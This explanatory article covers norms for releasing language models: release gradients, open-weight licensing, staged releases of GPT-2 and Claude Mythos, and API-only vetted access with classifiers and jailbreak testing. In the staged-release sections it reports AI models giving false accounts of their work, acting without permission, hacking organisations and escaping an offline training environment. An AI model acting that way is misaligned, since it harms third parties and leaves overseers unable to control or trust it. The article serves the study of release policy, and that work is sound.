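# Community norms for releasing and restricting access to language models, and whether access level should inform them

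## What it means to release a language model

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces text in reply, which it learns to do by training on a very large body of writing. Many recent models also accept images and sound. The organisation that trains a model, its developer, decides how much of it to share. Anthropic and OpenAI, two American companies, sell access to their strongest models but keep the models on servers they control. Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, puts its Kimi models online for anyone to download. A group of Swiss public institutions publishes a model named Apertus together with the data used to train it. Other models are used only inside the company that built them, and the public may not learn that they exist.

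The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines model release as making a trained model available for others to use, study, modify or build into their own systems. The developer must provide different things for these activities, since people can chat with a model through a web page but need the model itself to study how it works inside.

### The parts of a model

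The central part of a release is the weights, the billions of numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines, copy it and alter it. People usually alter a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on additional data to suit a particular purpose. Bengio and colleagues mention legal drafting and minority languages as two such purposes. Fine-tuning can also undo the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. Nobody can recall weights once they are public. A hosting site can delete the files, which deters casual seekers, but copies on private disks remain.

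Weights can't be used without inference code, which loads them and generates output. Training code, along with the scripts that filter and prepare the data, lets an outsider repeat the training or change it. Meta published inference code with its Llama models but withheld the training code.

If the training data is released, outsiders can check whether it includes private information, copyrighted books, or questions from a benchmark, a standardised test for comparing models. A model that has trained on a benchmark's questions gets an inflated score. A release can also include documentation, from a model card (a short account of the model's purpose, data and test results) to a technical report with the settings of every training stage.

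People can also use a model without receiving any of these parts. Most do so through a website or an app. Programmers use an API (application programming interface), which lets their own software send requests to a copy of the model on someone else's servers. The operator of that copy can log requests, block a customer or swap in another version, but can't do any of this with a model on the customer's own disk. Much of the argument about release concerns frontier models, those that match or exceed the most capable models in existence.

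### Four questions and six levels

In May 2022 Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models published *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms for the Release of Foundation Models*, an essay by Liang, Bommasani and colleagues. "Foundation model" is the centre's term for a general model that others adapt to many tasks. The essay divides the release decision into what a developer releases, to whom, when and how.

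Liang and colleagues divide a release decision into four questions: what to release, to whom, when, and how. What a developer releases can be a direct asset, which gives access to an existing model, or an indirect asset, which helps someone build one. Direct assets range from tests the developer runs on an outsider's behalf, to an API, to the weights. Indirect assets include papers, code, training data and computing power. The recipients can be colleagues the developer already trusts, applicants it approves after a public call, or everyone. When to release depends partly on the model, for instance on its safety tests, and partly on outside conditions, such as how much time has passed and what other models exist. The question of how covers what happens after release. Liang and colleagues want developers to maintain a release much as programmers maintain software, with a public way to report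 faults and notice to users when the model changes.

A year later Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, arranged the options along a single line instead.

| Level | What outsiders can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing; they may not know the system exists | Gopher (DeepMind) |
| Gradual or staged | Obtain more of the system in steps | GPT-2 (OpenAI) |
| Hosted | Use it through the developer's own interface | Midjourney, an image generator |
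| Cloud-based or API | Query it from their own software, sometimes fine-tune it | GPT-3 (OpenAI) |
| Downloadable | Run and modify it on their own hardware | OPT-175B (Meta) |
| Fully open | Also inspect and reuse the data and code | BLOOM (BigScience) |

Because the levels are ordered, Solaiman could plot systems over time, and found that language models had tended to become less open since OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019. Models with fewer than six billion parameters (roughly, weights) clustered towards the open end. The Stanford essay's four separate questions don't produce a trend line like this. The gradient also covers two situations that the essay leaves out. Liang and colleagues consider only research access, which excludes a commercial chatbot with millions of users, and they assume that a developer has something to release. Solaiman's gradient starts earlier, with systems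 known only to a few people inside the developer.

Placing releases on a single line also has drawbacks. A staged release is a schedule, so it does not fit well between two levels of access. GPT-2 is still labeled "staged" although anyone can now download it, because Solaiman sorts systems by their original method of release. The line also leaves out who gets access. Solaiman treats that selection, called gating, as a further choice on top of the hosted, API and downloadable levels. Some arrangements have no level on the line. Liang and colleagues point out that a developer could let researchers work directly on the weights inside a computing environment it controls. Those researchers would see far more than an API customer but could not take a copy of the weights with them.

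The two schemes conflict over whether publishing a paper counts as releasing a model. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, described Gopher in a paper but gave outsiders no access to the model, so Solaiman classes it as fully closed. Liang and colleagues count a paper as a form of release, because a well-funded organisation could use a sufficiently detailed one to build an equivalent model and misuse it. They add that in practice a paper is not enough to reproduce a model fully, and cite the logbook Meta kept of its training troubles.

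More recent evidence supports them on that. The Swiss team behind Apertus published its recipes, its code and a list of all its data. The latest version only extended an existing model, yet Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus 1.5*, estimate that its main training runs took roughly 2 million hours of work by graphics processing units (GPUs), the specialised chips that run models. They also describe faults that nobody could predict from a recipe. Training once slowed about tenfold, but only after a restart from a saved copy, and engineers traced the problem to a limit in the network software. A detailed paper therefore widens access mainly for organisations that already have a very large computer and the staff to run it, and Gopher was less closed to them than its label suggests.

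### Open-weight and open-source

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Journalists and companies often call such models "open source", a software term with a stricter meaning. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for models whose essential components, including code, data and documentation, are public on terms that let people use, study, modify and share them for any purpose, though they acknowledge that experts still disagree about which components are essential. Llama does not meet this definition because Meta withheld the training code and attached restrictive licence conditions.

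People still use "open source" in the looser sense. Moonshot AI called its Kimi K3 model open source, as Lv (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, but released it under a modified licence, which the model card, *Kimi K3*, identifies as the company's own "Kimi K3 License". Even specialists classify the same model differently. Solaiman gives BLOOM as a prominent example of full openness, while Bengio and colleagues, whose seven-level scale takes licences into account, put it one level below fully open because its licence restricts some uses.

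"Closed" is also used inconsistently. Bengio and colleagues note that people often apply it to every model without downloadable weights, including those with a public API. The narrower sense, no public access at all, is more useful because a model that anyone can query for a few dollars differs greatly from one that nobody outside the developer can use.

Apertus 1.5 does not fit these definitions neatly. ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released it on 24 July 2026 in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (CSCS, 2026). Xu and colleagues claim "full openness" for its weights, data, code, recipes and values, the last being a published charter of principles for the model's behaviour. The weights are licensed under Apache 2.0, a permissive licence. Every training dataset is public, but outsiders have to fetch third-party data from its original providers,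 so reproducing the model faithfully depends on those providers keeping their files online.

But to download the model from the Swiss AI Initiative's model card, *Apertus v1.5 8B*, a visitor must click to accept the licence and an acceptable use policy, and must share an email address and username. Solaiman holds that a fully open system cannot be gated, but it seems too harsh to downgrade Apertus 1.5 to "downloadable" for this step. Gating in Solaiman's sense means that people choose whom to admit in order to block high-risk uses, and nothing on the card suggests that anyone reviews the applicants. An outside developer posted a text-only version, *Apertus 1.5 8B*, with the same step copied from the original, and the site grants access to that version "automatically and immediately".

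The policy itself is harder to dismiss. In *Apertus*, a thread on the forum of the Open Source Initiative, which maintains a definition of open source, contributors found that the policy for the earlier Apertus 1.0 imposes duties that Apache 2.0 does not, including a promise to indemnify the two universities against claims arising from a person's use of the model. They also found that anyone who accepts the policy can pass the unmodified model on under Apache 2.0, and the next recipient need not accept the policy. If the same holds for version 1.5, the policy binds only the people who accept it, and not those who later get the model from them. Apertus 1.5 is an open-weight model on any definition, but whether it is also open-source depends on how seriously one takes such a restriction.

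Developers can also publish their training data without describing it well. In August 2026 an Irish research group graded the summary of training data that the Swiss team had prepared on a European Commission template. AIAL's *Apertus v1.5* (2026) gives the summary a C for transparency and a C+ for usefulness. The section on crawled web pages scored close to zero because the team disclosed that it used crawlers but gave no details. The grades apply only to that summary, and they predate the October technical report, in which Xu and colleagues describe the data at length. Still, part of what the team claimed as open was not yet available in the first weeks after release. In the July model card, the team said that the report, the training pipelines and the intermediate versions of the model would follow.

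Apertus 1.5 is also available at several levels of access. Public AI offers the smaller version as a chat service without a login (*With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland*, 2026), and CSCS runs an API for Swiss academics. About 50 engineers and experts from 15 organisations tested the weights a month before the public release. The sensible convention is to compare models by the deepest access open to the general public, since anyone who can download weights can also set up a chat service.

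### Available and accessible

Not everyone who can download a model can run it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes availability (whether a developer has published a component) from accessibility (whether people can use it). It divides accessibility into resourcing (hardware and money), technical usability (interfaces, skills and readable documentation) and utility (for example, whether the model handles the user's language or accepts images).

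Solaiman and colleagues illustrate resourcing with Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's model with 405 billion parameters. The weights take up 405 gigabytes of memory when stored at 8 bits, or one byte, per parameter. An H100, a widely used Nvidia GPU, holds 80 gigabytes and cost about $25,000 in early 2025. Solaiman and colleagues put the minimum at eight of them, or $200,000 before the price of the servers. At the original 16 bits, the weights take up 810 gigabytes and require eleven GPUs. Using the longest permitted input requires another 123 gigabytes and a twelfth GPU. GPT-4 was more accessible to many people, even though OpenAI never published its weights, because using it required only an internet connection. It also accepted images, which Llama 3.1 did not.

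The gap has widened for the largest models. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026, and Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that it has 2.8 trillion parameters. Only 104 billion are active at a time, but all must be available, and at about 4 bits each they take up some 1.4 terabytes. For the earlier Kimi K3, which is the same size, *Kimi K3* (2026), a recipe from the open-source project vLLM, specifies two servers of H200 chips, and *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB* describes one user's successful installation. Sixteen such chips would cost about $512,000 at the early-2025 price that Solaiman and colleagues quote.

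Most people will therefore use Kimi K3.1 Pro through someone else's servers, as they would a model without public weights. Moonshot's own API charges $2 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $10 per million of output. The public weights still matter to these users because other companies can host the model, and Moonshot cannot withdraw it from all of them. However, according to Metro Libre, a company that offers the model as a service and takes in more than $20 million a year must first sign an agreement with Moonshot.

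A model's size is not a reliable safeguard. A well-funded group can buy the chips needed to run a large model, and others can rent them by the hour. A model can also become easier to run after release, without any decision by the developer, as engineers find ways to compress it. Xu and colleagues report that outside testers compressed the larger Apertus 1.5 from the 132 gigabytes its weights take up in training to about 49, so that it runs on a single chip.

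### Who should decide

At present, each developer decides for itself how to release its models. Solaiman observed in 2023 that no standards body existed to define a responsible release, and that researchers in the field were split about evenly on whether developers are responsible for misuse of what they publish. Developers probably understand their systems best, but few employ the range of people needed to foresee what a system will do once it is widely used.

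Liang and colleagues see two problems with this arrangement. One careless release of a dangerous model could harm everyone, however careful other developers are, and organisations that decide alone keep having to discover the same harms for themselves. They propose a review board through which community norms could develop, meaning rules that developers follow partly because they expect others to follow them and to object to breaches. They care more about how the community decides than about which policy it chooses.

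Their answer to "when" depends partly on what other models exist, which raises a further difficulty. Withholding a new model prevents little if anyone can download one that does nearly everything it does, but if the downloadable models are far behind, publishing a frontier model's weights permanently changes what everyone can do. Yet a developer who reasons this way lets its least cautious competitor set the standard, and Bengio and colleagues warn that small additions to risk can accumulate into a large one. The reasoning also requires measuring how capable the models at each access level are. Researchers at Stanford attempted this later in 2022 with HELM, a set of benchmarks on which they compared models in three access categories, and asked whether the differences should influence what developers release.

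## Staged release

A developer can release a model in stages, widening access in steps and requiring a waiting period or a test result between them. This gives the developer an alternative to publishing or withholding the model when it does not know how the model compares with others or what people will do with it.

### Steps and gates

The stages of a release can differ in the size of the model, who can use it, or how fully they can access it. OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019 as a series of increasingly large models, each open to everyone from the day it appeared. With Claude Mythos Preview, in 2026, Anthropic kept the model the same and expanded the group of users from its own staff to about 50 organisations and then to about 200. In 2022, Stability AI planned to let the public use a hosted copy of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, and to publish the same model's weights later. Solaiman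 recounts that the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted copy went up.

Anthropic can reverse a stage of its release by cutting off a partner's access, but OpenAI could not withdraw even the smallest GPT-2 because it had published the model weights online at each stage.

A developer also needs a rule for when to move to the next stage. Solaiman defines staged release as a series of stages over a predetermined period, with the developer studying harms and watching for misuse between them. No standard length exists, and Solaiman estimates that serious research on social effects takes at least weeks and sometimes years. The developer could instead wait for a test result. Anyone can check whether a developer kept to a schedule, but a fixed schedule doesn't change with what people learn between stages. Waiting for a test result takes those findings into account, provided that the developer decides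 beforehand which result would count as a failure. If the model never passes, the developer ends up withholding the remaining stages.

### GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a passage of text for several coherent paragraphs. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, less than a fifth as many as the smaller Apertus 1.5 model. OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 to write fake news, impersonate others in email and automate abuse on social media, so it first published only the smallest of four versions, then released the rest over nine months. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) give OpenAI's own account of the process in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*.

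| Month in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility of its news stories (1–10) | Published alongside |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Not tested | Paper and blog post |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 | Sample outputs from all four sizes, for building detectors |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 | First version of the report |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 | Code for a detector, updated report |

Between releases, OpenAI shared the model with four research groups. Cornell University studied whether readers believed its output, and the Middlebury Institute studied how extremists might use it. The University of Oregon examined bias, and the University of Texas at Austin examined how easily software could detect text the model had written. Partners who signed OpenAI's standard agreement had to report progress every four weeks and submit any paper to OpenAI 30 days before sending it to a publisher.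 OpenAI could block publication, but only on safety grounds.

The credibility scores come from the Cornell study, in which Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain had each of the three larger models write 300 news stories from the opening sentence of a *New York Times* article about a seized North Korean cargo ship. A program removed stray advertisements, but nobody picked the best stories. Two hundred people per model each read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. The 774-million-parameter model scored significantly higher than the 355-million-parameter one. The largest model scored higher still, but that difference was not statistically significant. Some readers suspected fake news, but none wrote that the author might be a machine.

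OpenAI cited the largest model's small gain over the next size down as a reason to release it. This is a weak reason, because Kreps and McCain themselves expected the difference to become significant with more respondents, and 19 of 200 readers gave the largest model full marks on all three questions, against 14 for the smaller one.

The Middlebury group fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist writing, and it produced propaganda that mostly matched the ideology it was trained on. An existing detector was much less accurate on this text. OpenAI's simplest detector correctly classified 88% of samples when the smallest model wrote the fakes, but only 74% when the largest did. A stronger detector reached about 95% on the largest model, but OpenAI had estimated in August that a working system would need at least 99.9%.

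OpenAI's staff also watched public forums with a history of disinformation and hate campaigns. They saw people discussing spam and phishing but found no code for either, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. The participants seemed to know little about machine learning. Solaiman and colleagues concede that such monitoring would probably miss a government or a sophisticated criminal group.

Meanwhile, other groups replicated GPT-2, and by August OpenAI had spoken with more than five of them. Connor Leahy, at the Technical University of Munich, intended to publish a copy but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Two master's students at Brown University published the weights of a 1.5-billion-parameter model in August. According to *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, the students had no experience with language models, adapted the code of a similar system called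 Grover, and used about $50,000 worth of cloud computing from Google. They argued that OpenAI's delay could work only if GPT-2 were hard to reproduce, which they had just disproved, and that defenders needed large models to detect machine-written text.

In August, OpenAI planned to release the last version within a few months unless a partner's findings or misuse of the 774-million-parameter model changed its mind, but it did not specify what finding would be bad enough. By November, as OpenAI acknowledged, others had released even larger models, so the last three months of waiting had not kept a model of that size from anyone. OpenAI still completed the sequence on schedule, partly to give the field an example of a full staged release.

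### Three decisions in 2026

Anthropic began its staged release of Claude Mythos inside the company. Early signs in training suggested that the model was unusually capable, so for the first time Anthropic held a 24-hour review of a model's behaviour before letting staff use it widely. Internal use began on 24 February 2026. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), testers then found that Mythos Preview could discover and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. On 7 April the company announced that it would not make the model generally available. It gave access to organisations that maintain important software, for cybersecurity work only. Anthropic's programme page, *Project Glasswing*, lists Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners, along with more than 40 further organisations.

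Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 2 June that about 150 more organisations would join the project, each of which had to meet security requirements. A week later Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public. It had safeguards against hacking and dangerous biology, which Anthropic partly lifted for approved users of the parallel Mythos 5. Less than three months earlier, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient. The public had waited nine weeks from the April announcement and fifteen from the start of internal use. Access to Fable 5 later lapsed for a time, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists its restoration, followed by versions 5.1 and 5.2.

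No published threshold governed Anthropic's April decision to withhold Mythos Preview. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy ties safety measures to what a model can do, but Anthropic states in a footnote that the policy did not require it to withhold the model. The company made a judgement about this one model, and a later judgement about safeguards made public release possible.

OpenAI had planned to begin the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra in October, through ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex. It abandoned the plan on 28 September after internal tests, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. The model gave false accounts of what it had and had not done more often than its predecessor. It also continued tasks without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools when that could be unsafe. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves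 next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who described a trade-off and said that Astra "didn't quite meet the bar". Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model was less prone to "laziness", the tendency to slacken when a task gets difficult. OpenAI had to weigh that persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions.

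Some news outlets called this a pause and others a cancellation, which InfoCity's Russian-language report *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026) helps to explain. According to the report, OpenAI decided not to release version 6.1 but intended to investigate what had caused the faults and to train further GPT-6 models from the same base, so the underlying system might still reach the public in a later version.

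Anthropic announced its own pause on 30 November, in an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. The essay covers two decisions. Anthropic delayed the first phase of training its next model from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports separately that the company has held back the general release of some frontier models until its systems for detecting and preventing misuse reach a higher standard. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* confuses the two, and its headline gives January as the release date of the new Claude. January is only when training should start, and Anthropic may extend that delay. The release pause has no end date, and Anthropic judges for itself when its systems meet the standard.

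### The argument for waiting

The argument for staging has four premises: waiting yields information, the information arrives before serious harm does, rivals don't release an equivalent model in the meantime, and somebody uses the time. The premises don't all have to hold in full, since a company repairing its software benefits from a delay even if the developer learns nothing. But each premise fails in at least one of these cases, and a delay keeps the model from everyone who would have put it to good use.

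Most of what OpenAI learned about GPT-2 during the staged release did not depend on releasing anything. Kreps and McCain needed only stories that OpenAI generated for them, and OpenAI could have tested its detectors the same way, with text it generated itself. The public stages added the evidence from forums and examples of useful applications, such as grammar correction and code completion. The faults in GPT-6.1 Astra were also found without any outside users. Wider access adds more when the goal is to learn what many skilled people can do with a model on their own systems. Anthropic's first partners found more than 10,000 serious software flaws in about two months, which a small internal team would have struggled to match.

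Delaying a release to gather information is worthwhile only if the information can change the decision. With Astra, it clearly did. With GPT-2, the evidence pointed in both directions and the release went ahead on schedule. Solaiman and colleagues admit that they found it difficult to weigh benefits against harms before publication. Who gathers the evidence also matters. A developer that picks its own testers can drop those who embarrass it, or leave them fearing that it will. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes that a neutral "staged release board" choose who gets early access, but no such board did so in any of these cases.

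It is harder to judge whether the information came before serious harm. For GPT-2 it seems to have, though OpenAI was watching the places where amateurs talk. In 2026, harm came before release. In July OpenAI disclosed that its AI had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts downloadable models, and Anthropic reported that Claude had hacked three organisations, which staff discovered when they reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists these among several such incidents. On 20 September an OpenAI research model, not Astra, got out of an environment that was supposed to be offline and reached a public chatbot while still in training. Mint reports that monitoring software raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the training run went on for about two and a half hours.

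Staging customer access does not address events like these. To address them, staging would have to start with a developer's own staff and test environments, as Anthropic's did with Mythos. Even in that case, 24 hours was a short time for a review, and Anthropic acknowledges that it found problems in its safety processes only after internal use had begun.

The premise about rivals did not hold for GPT-2, since anyone could download an equivalent six months after the announcement. In the first months, however, OpenAI's caution influenced other developers. Grover's developers held back their larger versions, and AI21 Labs released only a 345-million-parameter model, arguing that versions of GPT-2 and Grover of the same size were already public. For a while, developers treated the size of OpenAI's latest release as an informal limit. OpenAI had no means of enforcing it, and it lasted until two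 students who disagreed with the reasoning behind it released a larger model.

Mythos fared better, as Anthropic's lead appears to have outlasted the staged release. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of the shelved model, on 3 September and said that it surpassed Anthropic's most advanced models, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). That was almost five months after Anthropic announced Mythos and nearly three after Fable 5 went on general sale. OpenAI also gave businesses access first so that they could fix vulnerabilities, copying Anthropic's method. But it promised the model to all paying ChatGPT users "over the coming days", as quoted in Willison's *GPT‑6 Astra* (2026), whereas Mythos partners had nine weeks before a comparable model went on public sale.

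Competition is one likely reason for the shorter wait. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a situation in which each party does better by pressing on, whatever the others do, though all would be better off if everyone held back. OpenAI faced a version of this in 2019, when it did not know whether or how soon other laboratories would publish something similar. Solaiman and colleagues recommended better channels between organisations but recognised that laboratories have legitimate reasons to keep unpublished work private. A leak can defeat a delay as thoroughly as a rival's release can, and each additional partner makes a leak more likely. Glasswing's partners query a hosted copy and do not hold the weights, which reduces that risk considerably.

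Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested slowing development to give society time "to harden around some of these new capability levels", according to Axios. For Mythos, hardening meant repairing software before attackers had a comparable tool. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the flaws its models find. In May 2026, less than two months into the head start, The Next Web reported 1,094 confirmed flaws of high or critical severity in open-source software, and 97 patches. Anthropic acknowledged that its model found flaws more easily than people could repair them.

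Anthropic's published figures are an imperfect measure. When the security firm VulnCheck reviewed the ledger after five months, it found many discrepancies, and the ledger still covered only a small fraction of the findings. Large partners seem to have used their time well. Anthropic reports that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks held over five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. These firms pay staff to write and ship repairs, while many open-source projects depend on volunteers, for whom a new report mostly means more work. A nine-week delay probably helped the companies on Anthropic's list a good deal but did rather little for the maintainers whose code much of the internet uses.

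Anthropic opened Fable 5 to the public without waiting for the repairs because it believed it had built adequate safeguards, so the developer itself made the most decisive use of the delay. The November pause, which Anthropic attributes to the state of its systems against misuse, suggests that the next models need stronger safeguards.

### Checking a delay from outside

Outsiders can rarely tell why a developer has not released a model. The developer might cite safety when the model is unfinished, too expensive to run or disappointing. Announcing a delay for safety also advertises the model, because it implies that the model is powerful. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) recounts that some researchers immediately called OpenAI's decision to delay the full GPT-2 model a publicity stunt, while others thought it a sensible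 precaution.

The cases differ in how much outsiders can verify. OpenAI eventually published every version of GPT-2, so researchers could repeat its tests. Anthropic gave outside testers, including government bodies, access to Mythos Preview, and some of the partners' patches are public. The evidence for GPT-6.1 Astra is OpenAI's description of tests on a model it does not intend to release. OpenAI does report that the model misreports its own work, though, and a company would be unlikely to advertise that.

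Delays in training are even harder to confirm. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos" and that the incentive to defect quietly is enormous, as quoted by Quartz (2026). A developer that keeps training while others stop could take the lead.

Developers reply that a delay is too costly to be a stunt. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Amodei wrote of "costly delays" to Anthropic's launches and considers six weeks significant given how fiercely the American laboratories compete. The company has also moved well over 100 technical employees towards security, alignment and monitoring. A developer earns nothing from the general public on a model it holds back, and rivals can use the delay to catch up.

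This reply has some force, and more for Anthropic than it would have had for OpenAI in 2019, which gave GPT-2 away. But a delay can also benefit a company financially. Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November, and HuffPost Greece, citing the *Financial Times*, reported that they were up 8% as news of the delay came out. One day's rise does not show that investors were rewarding caution, since share prices move for many reasons. To judge how much Anthropic gave up by delaying, an outsider would need to know which models were ready for sale and what they would have earned, and only Anthropic has that information.

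## API-only release and vetted access

Because Anthropic hosts Claude Mythos Preview itself, it can keep changing the terms of access after admitting partners. Any developer that releases a model only through an API can do the same.

### What a host can do

A request to Claude Fable 5 comes from a registered account, so Anthropic can identify the sender and limit how many more requests that account makes. Classifiers, separate AI systems that look for misuse, check the request. If they flag it as concerning cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user gets a notice. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that this happened in under 5% of sessions. Anthropic then keeps the exchange for 30 days, partly to look for attacks spread over many requests.

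After launch, a host can also correct its safeguards for every customer at once. Anthropic deliberately made Fable's classifiers too strict at first, and they diverted most questions about biology. It later adjusted them to raise fewer false alarms. With Fable 5.2, Anthropic usually passes flagged biology questions to a newer model, Opus 5, while flagged cybersecurity questions still go to Opus 4.8.

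If screening fails, the host can close the account or withdraw the model altogether. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) lists these among the powers a developer gives up by publishing weights.

Shevlane (2022) named this arrangement "structured access" and argued for it. Earlier debate about publication norms had mostly treated AI research as information that a developer either shares or withholds. Shevlane argued that an AI system is also a tool, which people can use without owning a copy. The developer needs to control how people use the system. It also needs to control modification and reproduction, because otherwise users could escape the limits on use by altering the model or building their own. Hosting the model serves both purposes because users never have access to the weights.

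With GPT-3, the early example, OpenAI prohibited customers from using the model for targeted political advertising and could enforce this by monitoring API use. Shevlane, in *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, connects this to the Collingridge dilemma, the theory that by the time a technology's effects become clear, nobody can reverse them. A host that discovers serious harm can still restrict what the model does or withdraw it. Shevlane argued against secrecy as much as against open publication. Many of the most capable models of the time had no outside users, so outside researchers could not look for their faults.

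The argument holds only if the host notices the harm and is willing to lose customers to stop it. It is also weaker when the host sells deeper access. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers used a developer's fine-tuning service to remove the safety training from its closed model. A provider can still at least detect such an attempt and stop it.

### One model, two products

Some requests are hard to screen because a defender and an attacker would word them identically. A company's security team may need a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) to find out how serious the flaw is, and a criminal would ask for the same code. A classifier that reads only the request has little basis for telling them apart, so vetted access adds information about the person asking.

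Anthropic does this by selling one underlying model under two names, Fable for everyone and Mythos for approved users. Approval covers one field at a time, so a security team gets the cybersecurity safeguards relaxed but keeps the ones for biology. Anthropic reports that the versions on sale since November 2026, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, score 74.6% and 75.3% on a benchmark of scientific research tasks. A Fable customer therefore seems to give up very little outside the restricted fields.

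This design relies heavily on the classifiers, because every Fable customer sends requests to a model that could do what Mythos does. Before the launch, Anthropic paid outsiders to search for a universal jailbreak, a method that lets a user work with the model as if it had no safeguards, and they found none in over 1,000 hours. But the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief first round of testing. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule out such methods, and aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can catch people using them.

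OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that removing the outer screen for approved users gave defenders little help with the most advanced work, such as building a chain of exploits or bypassing a login. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, completed 1.5% of these requests under the normal safeguards and 2.0% without the screen. The rate stayed low because the model itself had learned in training to refuse. OpenAI therefore trained a separate model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, which completed 95.0%. Keeping the specialised model separate means that an intruder who bypasses the screen around GPT-5.6 Sol still reaches a model inclined to refuse, but it also gives OpenAI another model to train, test and guard.

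### Who gets in, and who decides

OpenAI announced its programme in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), two months before Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to partners it had chosen. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted the two companies that April. OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, provided they passed identity checks, while Anthropic kept to its short list of partners.

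By the autumn Anthropic had moved much closer to OpenAI's approach. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), an independent researcher with a paid subscription and a passport can apply for the lowest tier and expect an answer within about two days. OpenAI now calls its own programme Daybreak.

| Tier | Who can apply | Work it is meant for | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming flaws | Anthropic |
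| Anthropic: Red Team | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Anthropic |
| Anthropic: Specialized | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids | Anthropic, with the US government |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, code review, checking repairs | OpenAI |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced security tests and vulnerability research | OpenAI |

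Anthropic publishes a list of the evidence it wants from applicants to its Red Team tier. A security firm can qualify with a recognised testing accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a catalogued flaw. A company's internal team has to name its leader, document the company's security programme and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Meeting the criteria does not guarantee a place. OpenAI's criteria are less specific, which makes it harder for applicants to prepare. They cover identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider field of cybersecurity, and applicants can only guess how OpenAI will judge the last of these.

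The tiers also differ in what individuals can get. Anthropic includes Mythos 5.2 in its lowest tier, with safeguards adjusted for defensive work. OpenAI's Blue tier leaves the standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra, and individuals can't apply for Red. A freelance researcher who needs a top model with fewer refusals is currently better off with Anthropic.

Some applicants have a poor chance of getting access, however skilled they are. In an October version of its programme page, Anthropic said that it is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. It also considers whether an applicant's legal environment could let someone compel access. OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region.

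Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI describes an appeal to anyone outside the company. Anthropic tells unsuccessful applicants that they can reapply after seven days, preferably with stronger evidence. It does mention appeals for its identity checks, for which it can consult records held by a contractor. OpenAI sometimes offers another attempt at verification, but says its support staff cannot override a decision or give details of the checks behind it.

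In the OpenAI user forum thread *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher at a large company describes how OpenAI's system kept rejecting their application, even though OpenAI's contractor had confirmed their identity. The researcher had passed Anthropic's check instantly. They were told on OpenAI's behalf that the programme allowed neither retries nor appeals, yet a colleague on the same team got in after several tries on different devices. This is one person's account, but OpenAI has admitted to another fault in its verification process. On correcting it, OpenAI removed access from the affected Blue users, apologised, and asked them to apply again with no promise of readmission.

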